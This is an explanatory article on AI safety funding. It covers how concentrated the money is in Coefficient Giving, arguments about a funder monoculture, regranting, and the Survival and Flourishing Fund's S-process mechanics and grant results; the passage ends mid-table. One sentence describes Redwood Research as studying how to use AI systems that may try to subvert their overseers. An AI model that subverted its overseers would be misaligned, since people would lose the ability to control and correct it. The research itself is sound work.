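# Regranting and shared grantmaking in AI safety: attempts to spread funding decisions beyond one dominant foundation

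## Why the concentration of AI safety funding worries people

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It includes technical research into making these systems behave as their designers intend, work on law and policy, and programs that train people for either. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fund their own safety teams. Outside such companies, charities, university groups and individual researchers do most of the work, and many of them rely on donations. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives far more than any other foundation.

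Several programs have tried to spread decisions about this money among more people. One method is regranting, in which a donor gives individuals their own budgets to fund projects they choose. These regrantors are usually experts who do this part-time. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, tried regranting in 2022, the year the exchange went bankrupt. Manifund, an online platform for public grants, has done it since 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which dates from 2019, has a panel score applications and direct money from its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers. Lightspeed Grants ran a single fast round in 2023, also funded largely by Tallinn.

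All of this is a lot of machinery, and it only makes sense if leaving the decisions with one well-staffed foundation does some harm.

### Who pays

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest, gives the best current picture of AI safety funding, with figures as of November 1. Many of the figures are guesses from public information, and some money is listed twice because one funder passed it to another.

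| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 | No |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | 12 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 | Yes |
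| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M | 1 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | 1 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10M | 2 | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 | Yes |

Based on these rows, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the listed money in 2025 and will supply about 54 percent in 2026 if all the funders carry out their plans. Most of that drop depends on two uncertain entries. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has not yet published a list of the AI grants it described in June and has no application process for them. The $200 million listed for Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. An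 earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed $350 million for Longview.

The figure in Coefficient's own row also depends on who is counting. Manifund got $409 million by adding up two public grant lists. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, counting technical safety, security and work to grow the field. It puts the foundation on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

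Funding was less concentrated a few years ago. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and SFF about $30 million. An update for 2024 put Open Philanthropy at $63.6 million of a $111.2 million total, and SFF at $13.2 million. These estimates count only research aimed at the risks of advanced AI, so they aren't directly comparable with the newer figures, and Coefficient's own figure for 2024 is more than twice as high. Still, the gap has clearly grown. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its technical safety grants alone came to $157 million in 2025, over four times the total SFF recommended for all causes that year.

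The smaller funders in the table are also not fully separate from the largest, Coefficient. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz joined SFF as a second donor in 2026 and is paying $29.03 million of that year's main round, while Tallinn is paying $34.10 million. Moskovitz also backs Lightcone Commons, a new program that uses a version of SFF's method. In 2025, Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that has started making small grants. Manifund reports all of this in its funder profiles.

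Coefficient Giving publishes requests for proposals on set topics, but it finds most of its grants through its own research. The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, which is under a tenth of the total. A researcher unknown to the large foundations is mostly limited to that money and whichever topics Coefficient has open at the time.

New donors may change AI safety funding again. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders promised 80 percent of their equity. Before the listing, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that new AI fortunes might add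 about $40 billion a year to American giving. That projection covers every cause and assumed that OpenAI would also list. Smith expects the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving to handle most of the money. If so, AI safety will have many more donors but perhaps no more people deciding what to fund.

A funder monoculture is a field in which one funder, or several that think alike, decides most of what gets funded. Even ten foundations can be a monoculture if they hire from the same circles, read the same forums and ask the same advisers, and a list of their names and dollar amounts will not show this.

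### What could go wrong

The simplest worry is that a dominant funder will overlook good projects. Suppose a funder overlooks one good project in three. Two such funders who judge independently will both overlook one in nine. But if the second relies on the same advisers as the first, it will tend to overlook the same projects, and the share that both overlook will stay close to one in three. When one funder dominates, no other funder of comparable size gives projects a second look, so the ones it overlooks go unfunded.

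Technical research had a similar problem. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a 2023 survey, relays a comment by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, that its AI teams were badly understaffed. Cotra was the only grantmaker there who worked mainly on technical safety, so for a while much of the money available to an entire branch of research depended on one person's time. In the letter, Berger admits to a slow start. In early 2025 the team concluded that better AI models had made experiments more fruitful and that the field now lacked money and people more than ideas. It published a detailed request for proposals, and its technical giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025.

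Nobody knows how much good work the delay prevented. The more than threefold increase in a year suggests that a fair number of fundable projects were already waiting, but AI models had also improved and the pool of researchers had grown, so some of those projects probably didn't exist in 2023.

A second worry is that applicants adapt to their funder. A charity that gets most of its budget from one foundation has a strong reason to consider, before it picks a project, whether the foundation will like it. The charity may also adapt sincerely, because people who read a funder's published priorities and talk to its staff often come to share its views. Those who don't are less likely to still be working in the field in three years. The effect gets stronger as a foundation does more to propose what should be worked on. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to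 found new safety organizations, with a list of the ones it would like to see. It also encourages existing grantees to propose bigger plans.

In his letter, Berger warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation decides that it has the answers and slots grantees into its plan "almost like subcontractors". Coefficient Giving used to fund whatever met its bar for cost-effectiveness, without much of a view about strategy, and Berger argues that this kept staff open to what grantees knew and they didn't. He wants to keep some of that openness while taking more initiative. It's unclear how much of it survives when the same people design the organizations and then judge them.

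Another worry is that concentrated funding discourages criticism. Someone who thinks the dominant funder's whole approach is wrong, or that a research program it favors is a dead end, has to weigh saying so against the risk to their next grant application. This can happen even if the funder never punishes anyone, as long as people are unsure whether it would. This is the hardest of the worries to check, because people who keep quiet leave no record, and the public evidence is mostly anecdotal.

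The worry is sharper when it concerns AI companies, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and Coefficient funds groups whose job includes scrutinizing Anthropic and its rivals. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces a *New York Times* report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. According to Manifund, Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures donate to a malaria charity any equity they get from investing in AI and biosecurity companies. These steps address the financial motive but don't help a researcher who disagrees with the funder's judgment.

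Last, a change of mind by one funder can end a line of work. Good Ventures has already withdrawn from several areas, and it's hard to see who would step in for a large grantee. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they try to subvert their overseers. That is at least $35 million a year, or roughly everything SFF recommended in 2025 ($34.33 million across 88 grants). SFF has more to give in 2026, but if Coefficient dropped Redwood, replacing the money would still take about half of SFF's budget for the year.

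Funding could also fall without funders changing their minds. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' value, because the next wave of donations is largely their stock. A crash in AI shares would then hit many donors at once, even if they think independently.

### A market with one buyer

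People who worry about concentrated funding often compare the field to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. The textbook case is a mining town with one employer. To attract one more miner, the company has to raise wages for all of them, so it hires fewer people and pays them less than competing employers would.

That part of the comparison fits AI safety badly. Coefficient makes no profit from cheap research, and it has been urging its grantees to spend more on computing power and salaries. Researchers can also take safety jobs at AI companies instead, which can pay them millions of dollars a year.

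The comparison to a market with one buyer fits much better when it comes to what gets produced. A seller whom the buyer turns down has no one else to sell to, so over time people stop making things the buyer doesn't want. The comparison also suggests that the most exposed groups are those whose work no company would pay for and no government has taken on. A researcher who studies how to test models for dangerous abilities can get a job at an AI company, but someone who campaigns for a halt to AI development probably can't.

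### The replies

Defenders of a dominant funder have decent answers to some of this.

Deciding whether a research agenda deserves tens of millions of dollars takes time and expertise, and Coefficient has more staff for this than other funders. Manifund estimates that it has 75 staff for AI safety, compared with 65 at the other twelve funders in the table combined. Of the 75, 43 work on grants in teams focused on AI, and the other 32 represent a share of the foundation's operations, communications and partnerships staff. Many of the other funders rely on part-time reviewers who have another job and may lack the time and expertise to judge many proposals well.

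A large funder also saves effort because it can investigate an applicant once, whatever the size of the grant, whereas ten small funders may each investigate the same applicant. Some projects cannot exist without a large funder. Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about two and a half times what SFF recommended in its whole main round for 2026.

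The common complaint that large funders are slow is getting weaker. Coefficient Giving now typically asks for active sign-off from only one person besides the grant's main investigator, and it approved $10 million for an institute planned by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. The complaint still has force for small grants. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the launch post for a site that collects applications and reviews in public, argues that large funders take months and can't handle grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Coefficient seems to partly agree, since in September 2026 it handed BlueDot its program for people changing careers into AI safety, along with a grant to support it.

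Multiple funders also have to coordinate. Two who don't talk can both pay for the same project in full, or each can hold back and wait for the other. And the more funders there are, the more likely a harmful project is to find one that will back it. A single funder avoids the first two problems fairly easily, but it isn't obviously safer from the third, because nobody is in a position to talk it out of a bad idea.

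Critics of this concentration have the most trouble answering an arithmetical point. Most of the money exists because one couple chose to give it. If one donor supplies 72 percent of a field's funding, that donor also supplies 72 percent of the average grantee's budget, weighted by size, however the grants are distributed. One charity can reduce its own dependence to 40 percent only if others go above 72. Small charities may manage this, but most large ones can't because they make up too much of the average. The quick ways to lower that average are for the donor to give less or for the charities to shrink, and hardly anyone who cares about AI safety wants either.

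This seems right about the money, but a donor who supplies most of a field's money can still let other people decide where half of it goes, which is the basic idea behind regranting. The point about expert staff has a similar limit. Forty-three people working on AI grants have a lot of expertise, but they share leaders and priorities, so they are unlikely to make their mistakes independently. Coefficient also names staff time as the main thing that keeps it from doing more, which is another reason to want other people making grants.

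### What Coefficient Giving says about it

The foundation has itself made many of the same arguments as its critics. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* called for new donors and said that "others can correct our blind spots and make new bets". It gave the foundation's slow start on technical safety as an example of a blind spot. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, had set up a pooled fund in 2023, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The foundation wrote that it was relieved this fund was already supporting some technical safety work independently.

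It gives three further reasons. Good Ventures won't support some good opportunities, such as certain conservative groups that work on AI policy. Policy groups also need donors who suit their audience. For example, a right-of-center think tank is more persuasive with right-of-center funding, and a group in Brussels does better with European funding. Finally, the field is small. Coefficient estimates that climate philanthropy in 2023 was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024.

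From this, the foundation concludes that it can typically point outside donors to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. A good part of that multiplier may come from matching. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group's ceiling is 50 percent, each outside dollar lets Good Ventures add another, so the outside donor has in effect moved two. The rest of the multiplier is a judgment that outsiders can't check, from an organization that was recruiting donors at the time. The multiplier should also shrink as more donors take the best of the remaining opportunities. But even a multiplier of 2 would mean that concentration makes AI safety funding significantly less effective, by the estimate of the people best placed to know.

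Bringing in other donors only partly addresses the concentration. Coefficient advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, that in 2025 the foundation directed over $200 million from donors other than herself and Moskovitz, across all its causes. This gives grantees more supporters, but where those donors follow Coefficient's recommendations, the same staff still choose the grants. The post also refers donors to Longview and Zhang's fund, which both make their own decisions.

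### Four things to diversify

"More diverse funding" can mean at least four different things, and arguments about it tend to slide from one to another.

One concern is where the money comes from, and whether the field would keep going if a particular donor lost interest or lost their fortune. Adding donors doesn't always reduce this risk. SFF's 2026 round had two donors instead of one, but the second was Moskovitz, so SFF became less independent of the money behind Coefficient.

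Concentration also depends on who judges the grants. The number of donors doesn't determine the number of judges, since one donor can appoint a dozen judges and a dozen donors can all defer to one adviser. Adding judges spreads decisions only if the judges would disagree with each other and their disagreement can change where money goes. If a panel averages its members' scores, it may still make the choices its middle member would make, even when the members' views vary.

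Adding funders does not necessarily widen the set of recipients. New judges with money from a new donor might pick the same well-known organizations that Coefficient already supports. Those organizations would be a bit more secure with a second backer, but nothing would change for people who could not get funding before. To see whether new funders have changed who gets supported, one has to look beyond a list of grants and ask which were counterfactual, meaning that without them the work would not have happened, or would have happened later or on a smaller scale.

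The last form of diversity is in the kinds of research funded. Twenty new groups that all test language models for dangerous abilities would add many recipients without broadening the field's research. The worry about blind spots is about this form of diversity, which is also the hardest to measure because somebody has to decide when two projects count as different in kind.

SFF, the FTX Future Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund each need testing on all four, because passing one is very little evidence of passing the others. Tallinn's money, for instance, is independent of Good Ventures, but that alone doesn't show whether his panels choose different people.

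## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines its recommenders' judgments

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". A panel of recommenders values each application, software turns these valuations into grant amounts, and the donor sees the result before committing any money. The most detailed public account comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who served as a recommender in the second half of 2021, when the panel allocated about $9.6 million. SFF has since kept the core of the method but changed a fair amount of the surrounding procedure.

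### Who sits on the panel

In 2021, Tallinn listed people he thought would make good recommenders, with some input from the other donors, and asked whether they wanted to take part. He then chose the final group using a few rules of thumb and some randomness, aiming for varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning members. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), the round had six recommenders and three donors: Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and the Casey and Family Foundation. Three of the recommenders stayed anonymous. The 2024 and 2025 rounds had twelve recommenders each.

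The random step makes it harder to predict who will get a seat, but all the candidates come from a list that the main donor wrote. The six judges' opinions also aren't fully independent. Mowshowitz isn't part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. He found that most of the panel reasoned in the movement's terms, and that only one other recommender shared many of his worries about it.

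### How they value an application

The recommenders first look through the list of applicants and declare conflicts of interest, which the panel then votes on. A recommender with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but can't fund it or otherwise join the discussion. Any other recommender can still fund the applicant.

Each recommender then gives every application a marginal value function. This is a curve stating how much good the next dollar to a project would do, given what the project already has. The 2021 software had three settings for it:

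- the value of the first dollar
- the amount of money beyond which another dollar would do no good
- how the curve bends between those two points, with a straight line as the default

The list included a pretend applicant called "hold", which stood for saving the money for a later round. Recommenders could use it to say that none of the remaining applicants was worth funding.

A recommender who multiplies every value by ten gets the same grants, but the ratios between values matter a lot. Suppose the first dollar is worth 100 at the best project and 10 at the runner-up. If the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero, the best project gets 90 percent of the most it could use before the runner-up gets anything. Mowshowitz thought honest estimates would often differ by this much or more, but nobody on the panel entered gaps that large. Their numbers were closer to rankings,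 which probably spread the money across more applicants than their beliefs justified.

The recommenders then discuss their judgments. The 2021 panel held four meetings, each lasting hours, and its members also talked to each other and to applicants in between. The software flags where recommenders disagree, and the panel votes on which topics to discuss. In the second round of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) used approval voting, so each member could back as many topics as they liked. Recommenders don't have to agree. They revise their own curves as they learn more, until the end of the last meeting, when the numbers become final.

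### Taking turns

To turn the curves into grants, the software simulates each recommender. The simulated recommenders take turns giving $1,000 to whichever project they value most at that point, until the money runs out. Each gift moves the project further along everyone's curve, so the next dollar to that project is worth less to every recommender.

In a simple example, recommenders A and B have $50,000 each. A values the first dollar to project X at 10 and the first dollar to project Y at 5, and sees no value in project Z. B values the first dollar to Z at 10 and the first dollar to Y at 5, and sees no value in X. Each of these values falls linearly to zero as the project's funding rises to $100,000.

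A gives the first $1,000 to X. The next dollar to X is worth 9.9 to A, still almost twice as much as a dollar to Y. The value of another dollar to X falls to 5 only once X has $50,000, which is when A runs out of money. B does the same with Z, so X and Z get $50,000 each, and Y, the only project both recommenders like, gets nothing.

Averaging gives a very different result. The first dollar to X has an average value of 5 (10 from A and 0 from B), as does the first dollar to Y or Z. The three averaged curves are identical, so each project gets a third of the $100,000.

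| How the money is divided | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, $50,000 each | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Averaging, $100,000 in total | $33,333 | $33,333 | $33,333 |
| Taking turns, $75,000 each | $62,500 | $25,000 | $62,500 |
| Taking turns, $75,000 each, A enters zero for Y | $75,000 | $16,667 | $58,333 |

Both recommenders prefer the average here, which is somewhat awkward for the S-process. By each recommender's own numbers, the even split is worth 11 percent more in total than taking turns. When A's simulated self chooses between X and Y, it doesn't count the value B places on money for Y. Both of them therefore spend too little on the project they share.

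SFF says it deliberately designed the system to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the grants don't represent the group's average opinion. That makes sense if A has noticed something about X that B missed, because averaging would give less weight to what A knows, but it makes less sense if A is wrong about X.

When the recommenders take turns with $75,000 each, both eventually get far enough down their lists to give Y something. But if A expects B to pay for Y, A may be tempted to enter zero for Y and put everything into X. By A's true values, this leaves A about 1 percent better off and B about 9 percent worse off. Mowshowitz wrote that there were plenty of opportunities for this kind of misreporting in 2021, but he believed that everyone on the panel had tried to report honestly.

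Averaging has its own weakness, because the grants then depend on the size of each judge's numbers. If B doubled every value, taking turns would still give the same grants, but a plain average would raise Z's grant to about $54,000 and cut X's to about $8,000.

SFF now uses both approaches. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of all the others'. It directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million that SFF recommended that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the synthetic recommender directed $3.58 million of $34.33 million in 2025, and that SFF weights the average so that each recommender has equal influence. This weighting should stop recommenders from gaining by inflating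 their numbers.

The 2025 results contain real versions of X and Y. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the synthetic mean, so it probably had fairly broad support but few strong backers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, got nothing from the synthetic mean and $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from three recommenders. The rest of the panel didn't necessarily dislike it, because a large early gift also lowers the value of the next dollar for everyone else. About nine-tenths of the money still goes through individual recommenders.

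In 2021, neither method let recommenders enter a number below zero, so a project they thought was actively dangerous could score no lower than one they thought was merely useless. Recommenders relied on persuading each other instead, and several applicants that some had planned to fund got nothing after others called them harmful. Mowshowitz wanted SFF to allow negative numbers and display them prominently. The round had started with a rule that one objection would keep a grant off the public list, though the grant would still be paid. The recommenders unanimously scrapped the rule because anyone who didn't object would have seemed to endorse the grant. SFF now puts an asterisk next to a grant if a recommender wants to disown it publicly, but still pays it.

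### The donor goes last

Recommenders don't know in advance how much money they will direct, so their curves have to make sense for a wide range of budgets. The donor sets those budgets by filling in the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how valuable it is to send the next dollar through that person. Recommenders the donor trusts more get more money to direct.

In 2021 this produced a modest spread, with the recommender who directed the most money giving about twice as much as the one who directed the least. The spread was much wider in 2025. By then SFF had split its panel into a Main Track with six recommenders and two specialized tracks with three each. The Freedom Track is for work on keeping AI from concentrating power, and the Fairness Track is for work on using AI to help people who have little power. SFF expected each specialized track to direct $2 million to $4 million,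 but Fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million and Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the whole Main Track. The announcement doesn't give Tallinn's curves, so it's hard to say how much of this gap reflects his trust in particular people and how much reflects the number of projects they wanted to fund.

Oliver Habryka helped build the S-process, sat on the 2021 panel and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he explained to Austin Chen the case for letting the donor decide last. A rich person who sets up a foundation has to trust its staff with a fortune before seeing any of their decisions. In the S-process, the donor can read the recommenders' reasoning, move a slider, and see which grants another million dollars would pay for. A donor who dislikes the results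 can give less or pull out. The donor can also check whether any recommender has gamed the numbers and send less money through that recommender.

SFF has used the same simulation to recruit other donors. It can tell them where the next few million dollars would go more specifically than most foundations can. For its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF reran the round with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received another $220,000 in the smaller scenario and $1.21 million in the larger one.

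This leaves Tallinn with a lot of power. He helps choose the panel, decides how much each member's judgment counts and can adjust the final amounts. He can also ignore the panel. In 2023, he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at MIT before the round had finished, and the panel recommended $223,000 for the group. The S-process spreads out the work of finding and comparing projects, and a single enthusiastic panel member can get a project funded that Tallinn would never have picked, provided he trusts that member's judgment.

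### What applicants have a reason to do

Mowshowitz also advised organizations seeking money from a process like this, though he made clear that he disliked much of his own advice. The most obvious tip was to apply, since too few groups did, and another was to ask for a lot of money.

Asking for a lot works because of the straight-line default. Suppose a recommender's money runs out when the next dollar is worth 5 everywhere. A project whose first dollar is worth 10 then gets half of the most it could use. If it convinces the recommender that it could use $100,000, it gets $50,000. If it convinces the recommender that it could use $1 million, it gets $500,000. More generally, if the first dollar is worth *v*, the most the project could use is *M*, and the money runs out at a value of *c*, then

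grant = *M* × (1 − *c*/*v*)

So the grant grows in proportion to *M*, which can easily outweigh quality. A weaker project whose first dollar is worth 6, but which could supposedly use $1 million, gets about $167,000, more than three times as much as the better project with the $100,000 ceiling.

Some of this is reasonable, because a group that can use ten times as much money should usually get more. But the recommender sets *M* after reading the applicant's request, and people tend to anchor on the first number they see. The default also underfunds small, well-defined projects. If a group needs exactly $200,000 and the recommender enters that as its maximum, the group gets $100,000 by the same arithmetic. To give it the full amount, the recommender has to either enter $400,000, which overstates what the group can use, or bend the curve so sharply that it no longer reflects what they believe.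 SFF planned an update that would accept any falling curve, which would help with this last problem but do little about anchoring.

Money that arrives this way can also change the organization. A group that receives more than it needs is under pressure to spend it, partly because unspent money makes it harder to raise more. The 2021 panel told a few grantees they needn't hurry to spend the money, though Mowshowitz wasn't sure this advice would help.

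His other advice follows mostly from how little time the recommenders had. They seriously investigated only some applicants, usually with one person spending a few hours on each, and made some six- or seven-figure grants after little investigation, so it helps to be easy to understand. A group that fitted an existing cause area and had a standard story about its impact, such as writing papers on AI policy, won the panel's approval fairly easily. A project that would probably fail but would matter enormously if it worked had a harder time, because the panel looked for competence and a record of concrete successes.

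Applicants who knew insiders also had an advantage, because they heard about the fund and knew what recommenders looked for. A recommender who knew an applicant, or trusted someone who did, could skip hours of checking that an unknown applicant would need. People from familiar organizations also got the benefit of the doubt more often. But a tie that was too close could hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from the decision on Lightcone, and he thought this had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

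This is one recommender's view of one round, and Mowshowitz is a harsh critic of the movement that most of the panel drew on. His point about large requests doesn't depend on his opinions, since anyone can check the arithmetic. His points about insiders and easy stories rest more on impression, but you'd expect both patterns from part-time judges with a long list of applications.

The 2021 round also had an unusually large budget, largely because of the cryptocurrency boom. Any one recommender given the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant therefore mostly needed one recommender to consider it good enough, and how it compared with other applicants mattered less. By 2025, the recommenders' curves supported at least $15 million more in grants than Tallinn gave, so applicants probably face more competition now.

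### Getting in front of the panel

The biggest change for applicants since 2021 is a screening step before the panel's review. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules, an application is guaranteed a place in the round only if it has received a speculation grant, a quick early grant from one of SFF's budget holders. These budget holders, called speculators, are chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. Recommenders can add other applications themselves but rarely do, and over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant.

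Once an application has its place, every recommender must at least skim it. Habryka told Chen that this was "insane", because most applications are irrelevant to most recommenders, who should stick to subjects they know. He's probably right that it wastes time. Still, one enthusiastic recommender is enough in this system, so there is some value in giving an unknown applicant a chance to interest all twelve.

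The paperwork is another obstacle. Chen, who has applied on behalf of Manifund, called SFF's application the most complicated he had ever seen, though he liked that the grants come without restrictions. Habryka agreed that it was too complicated and said he had tried for years to get SFF to simplify it. He wasn't neutral, since he was planning a competing program at the time and Lightcone regularly gets money from SFF.

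Since 2025, SFF has also let applicants take some or all of their grant as a matching pledge, which pays out only as they raise money from other donors. Applicants who agree get a boost in the algorithm, which takes into account the good that the outside money would do. They choose their own matching rate. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, chose 25 cents per outside dollar, so it has to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000. Matching pledges made up $9.7 million of the 2025 total. They encourage grantees to have more than one supporter, but favor groups that already know other donors.

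For 2026, SFF added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and an expected $2 million to $4 million. SFF says they are meant to reach work that earlier rounds may have overlooked.

SFF's organizers can also block funding for groups that its budget holders want to support. Habryka said that in 2026 they blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organizations, after about 25 groups had in effect heard that they would get the money. He guessed that this held up roughly $3 million to $10 million.

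## What the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels chose to fund

Mowshowitz found that most of the $9.6 million his panel allocated in the second half of 2021 went to organizations whose application titles had effective altruist branding. SFF has no formal tie to effective altruism, and he wrote that the person who runs the fund doesn't identify with the movement.

Branding is a crude measure because effective altruists had founded many of the groups that worked on these risks, so even a panel of outsiders might have funded a lot of them. Still, the list was fairly conventional, even though SFF designed its method so that one enthusiastic judge could fund something unusual.

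One reason is the round's large budget. If one recommender ranks a project first and another ranks it fifteenth, but both can afford their top twenty, the project gets funded either way.

The panel's choices also depended on who applied, so a recommender with unusual tastes could do little with the usual applicants. No animal welfare charity applied, and some applications had nothing to do with SFF's mission, including one to take children in Flint, Michigan, fly fishing. When Mowshowitz realized that recommenders could invite applicants, he brought in one, Emergent Ventures India.

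The recommenders also had reasons to agree with the donors and each other. They were spending other people's money, so they had to weigh their own view of a project against what Tallinn and the other donors would think of it. Anyone who disagreed too much risked getting a smaller budget and not being invited back. The quick impressions they relied on also often came from the same circles and from earlier funding decisions.

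Discussion softened some of the remaining disagreements. Ought was building research tools on GPT-3, an early language model, and Mowshowitz's first instinct was that this would do harm because it would speed up shallow research more than original thinking. Others on the panel were positive, and some seemed to be relying on knowing the people involved. He eventually decided that the expected value was positive, stopped objecting and left the funding to others. That may have been the right decision, but a dissenting judge who does this can end up having little influence.

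### Separate tracks for freedom and fairness

SFF's budget has grown a lot since then, as the totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show.

| Year | Total | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, last quarter | $2.0M | One |
| 2020 | $5.4M | Two |
| 2021 | $19.4M | Two |
| 2022 | $18.1M | Two |
| 2023 | $42.3M | Two, including $9.6M through Lightspeed Grants |
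| 2024 | $24.0M | A general round and one for AI hardware |
| 2025 | $34.9M | One |

Without the Lightspeed money, the total is about $136 million. Every round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded SFF's estimate, sometimes by a factor of two, possibly because Tallinn tends to give more after seeing what the panel wants to fund.

In its 2024 hardware round, SFF put $4.1 million into devices that could enforce agreed rules on how AI chips are used. That year it also set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. SFF broadened its panel most by creating the Freedom and Fairness tracks.

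The Fairness recommenders directed $2.26 million in 2024. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant table, 93 percent of that money went to nine groups that neither the Main nor the Freedom recommenders funded. About half went to university groups, including Emma Pierson's at Berkeley and the AI Governance Lab at Brown.

None of those nine groups appears in the 2025 table, though some may not have applied again. Only 28 percent of that year's Fairness money went to groups that the other two tracks left out entirely. That measure is a bit strict, since it excludes the Centre for the Governance of AI because of a $7,000 contribution from the Freedom recommenders and an Oxford program because of $12,000. With those two included, the share is 54 percent.

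The Freedom track had a similar drop, from 55 percent in 2024 to 14 percent in 2025. Excluding contributions of up to $20,000 from the other tracks, the figure fell from 62 percent to 36 percent. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because the Freedom recommenders had over four times as much money to direct in 2025. Recommenders with more money go further down their lists, so their choices overlap more.

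The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that recommenders crossed track boundaries "substantially" in 2025. The Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, but applications flagged for the Freedom track received $11.82 million from all recommenders combined. So at least $2.17 million from the Freedom recommenders must have gone to applicants who hadn't flagged that track.

The tracks are probably better understood as a way to add judges than as a way to reserve money for a topic. In both years, the three Freedom recommenders were Mowshowitz, Nell Watson, who works on AI ethics, and an anonymous third. Mowshowitz, who had complained about the 2021 results, was now on a track that directed about 41 percent of the money.

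### Where the 2025 money went

SFF expected to give $10 million to $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.33 million. The Main recommenders directed $14.97 million of it and the Freedom recommenders almost as much. The Fairness recommenders and the simulated average of all the recommenders accounted for the rest.

About $29.4 million, or 86 percent of the total, went to work on AI, give or take about $1.2 million depending on how one counts organizations that work on several causes. Biosecurity received roughly $2.6 million, and the remaining $2.3 million or so went to fertility, longevity, forecasting, mathematics and other risks. Earlier rounds gave a larger share to causes such as preventing nuclear war, so SFF's range of causes has narrowed even though it has more judges than it used to.

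The table below shows who directed the eight grants above $1 million and three others that relied heavily on the simulated average. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Organization | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 | 2,035 |
| AI Policy Institute | 958 | 584 | 0 | 93 | 1,635 |
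| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1,245 | 26 | 0 | 40 | 1,311 |
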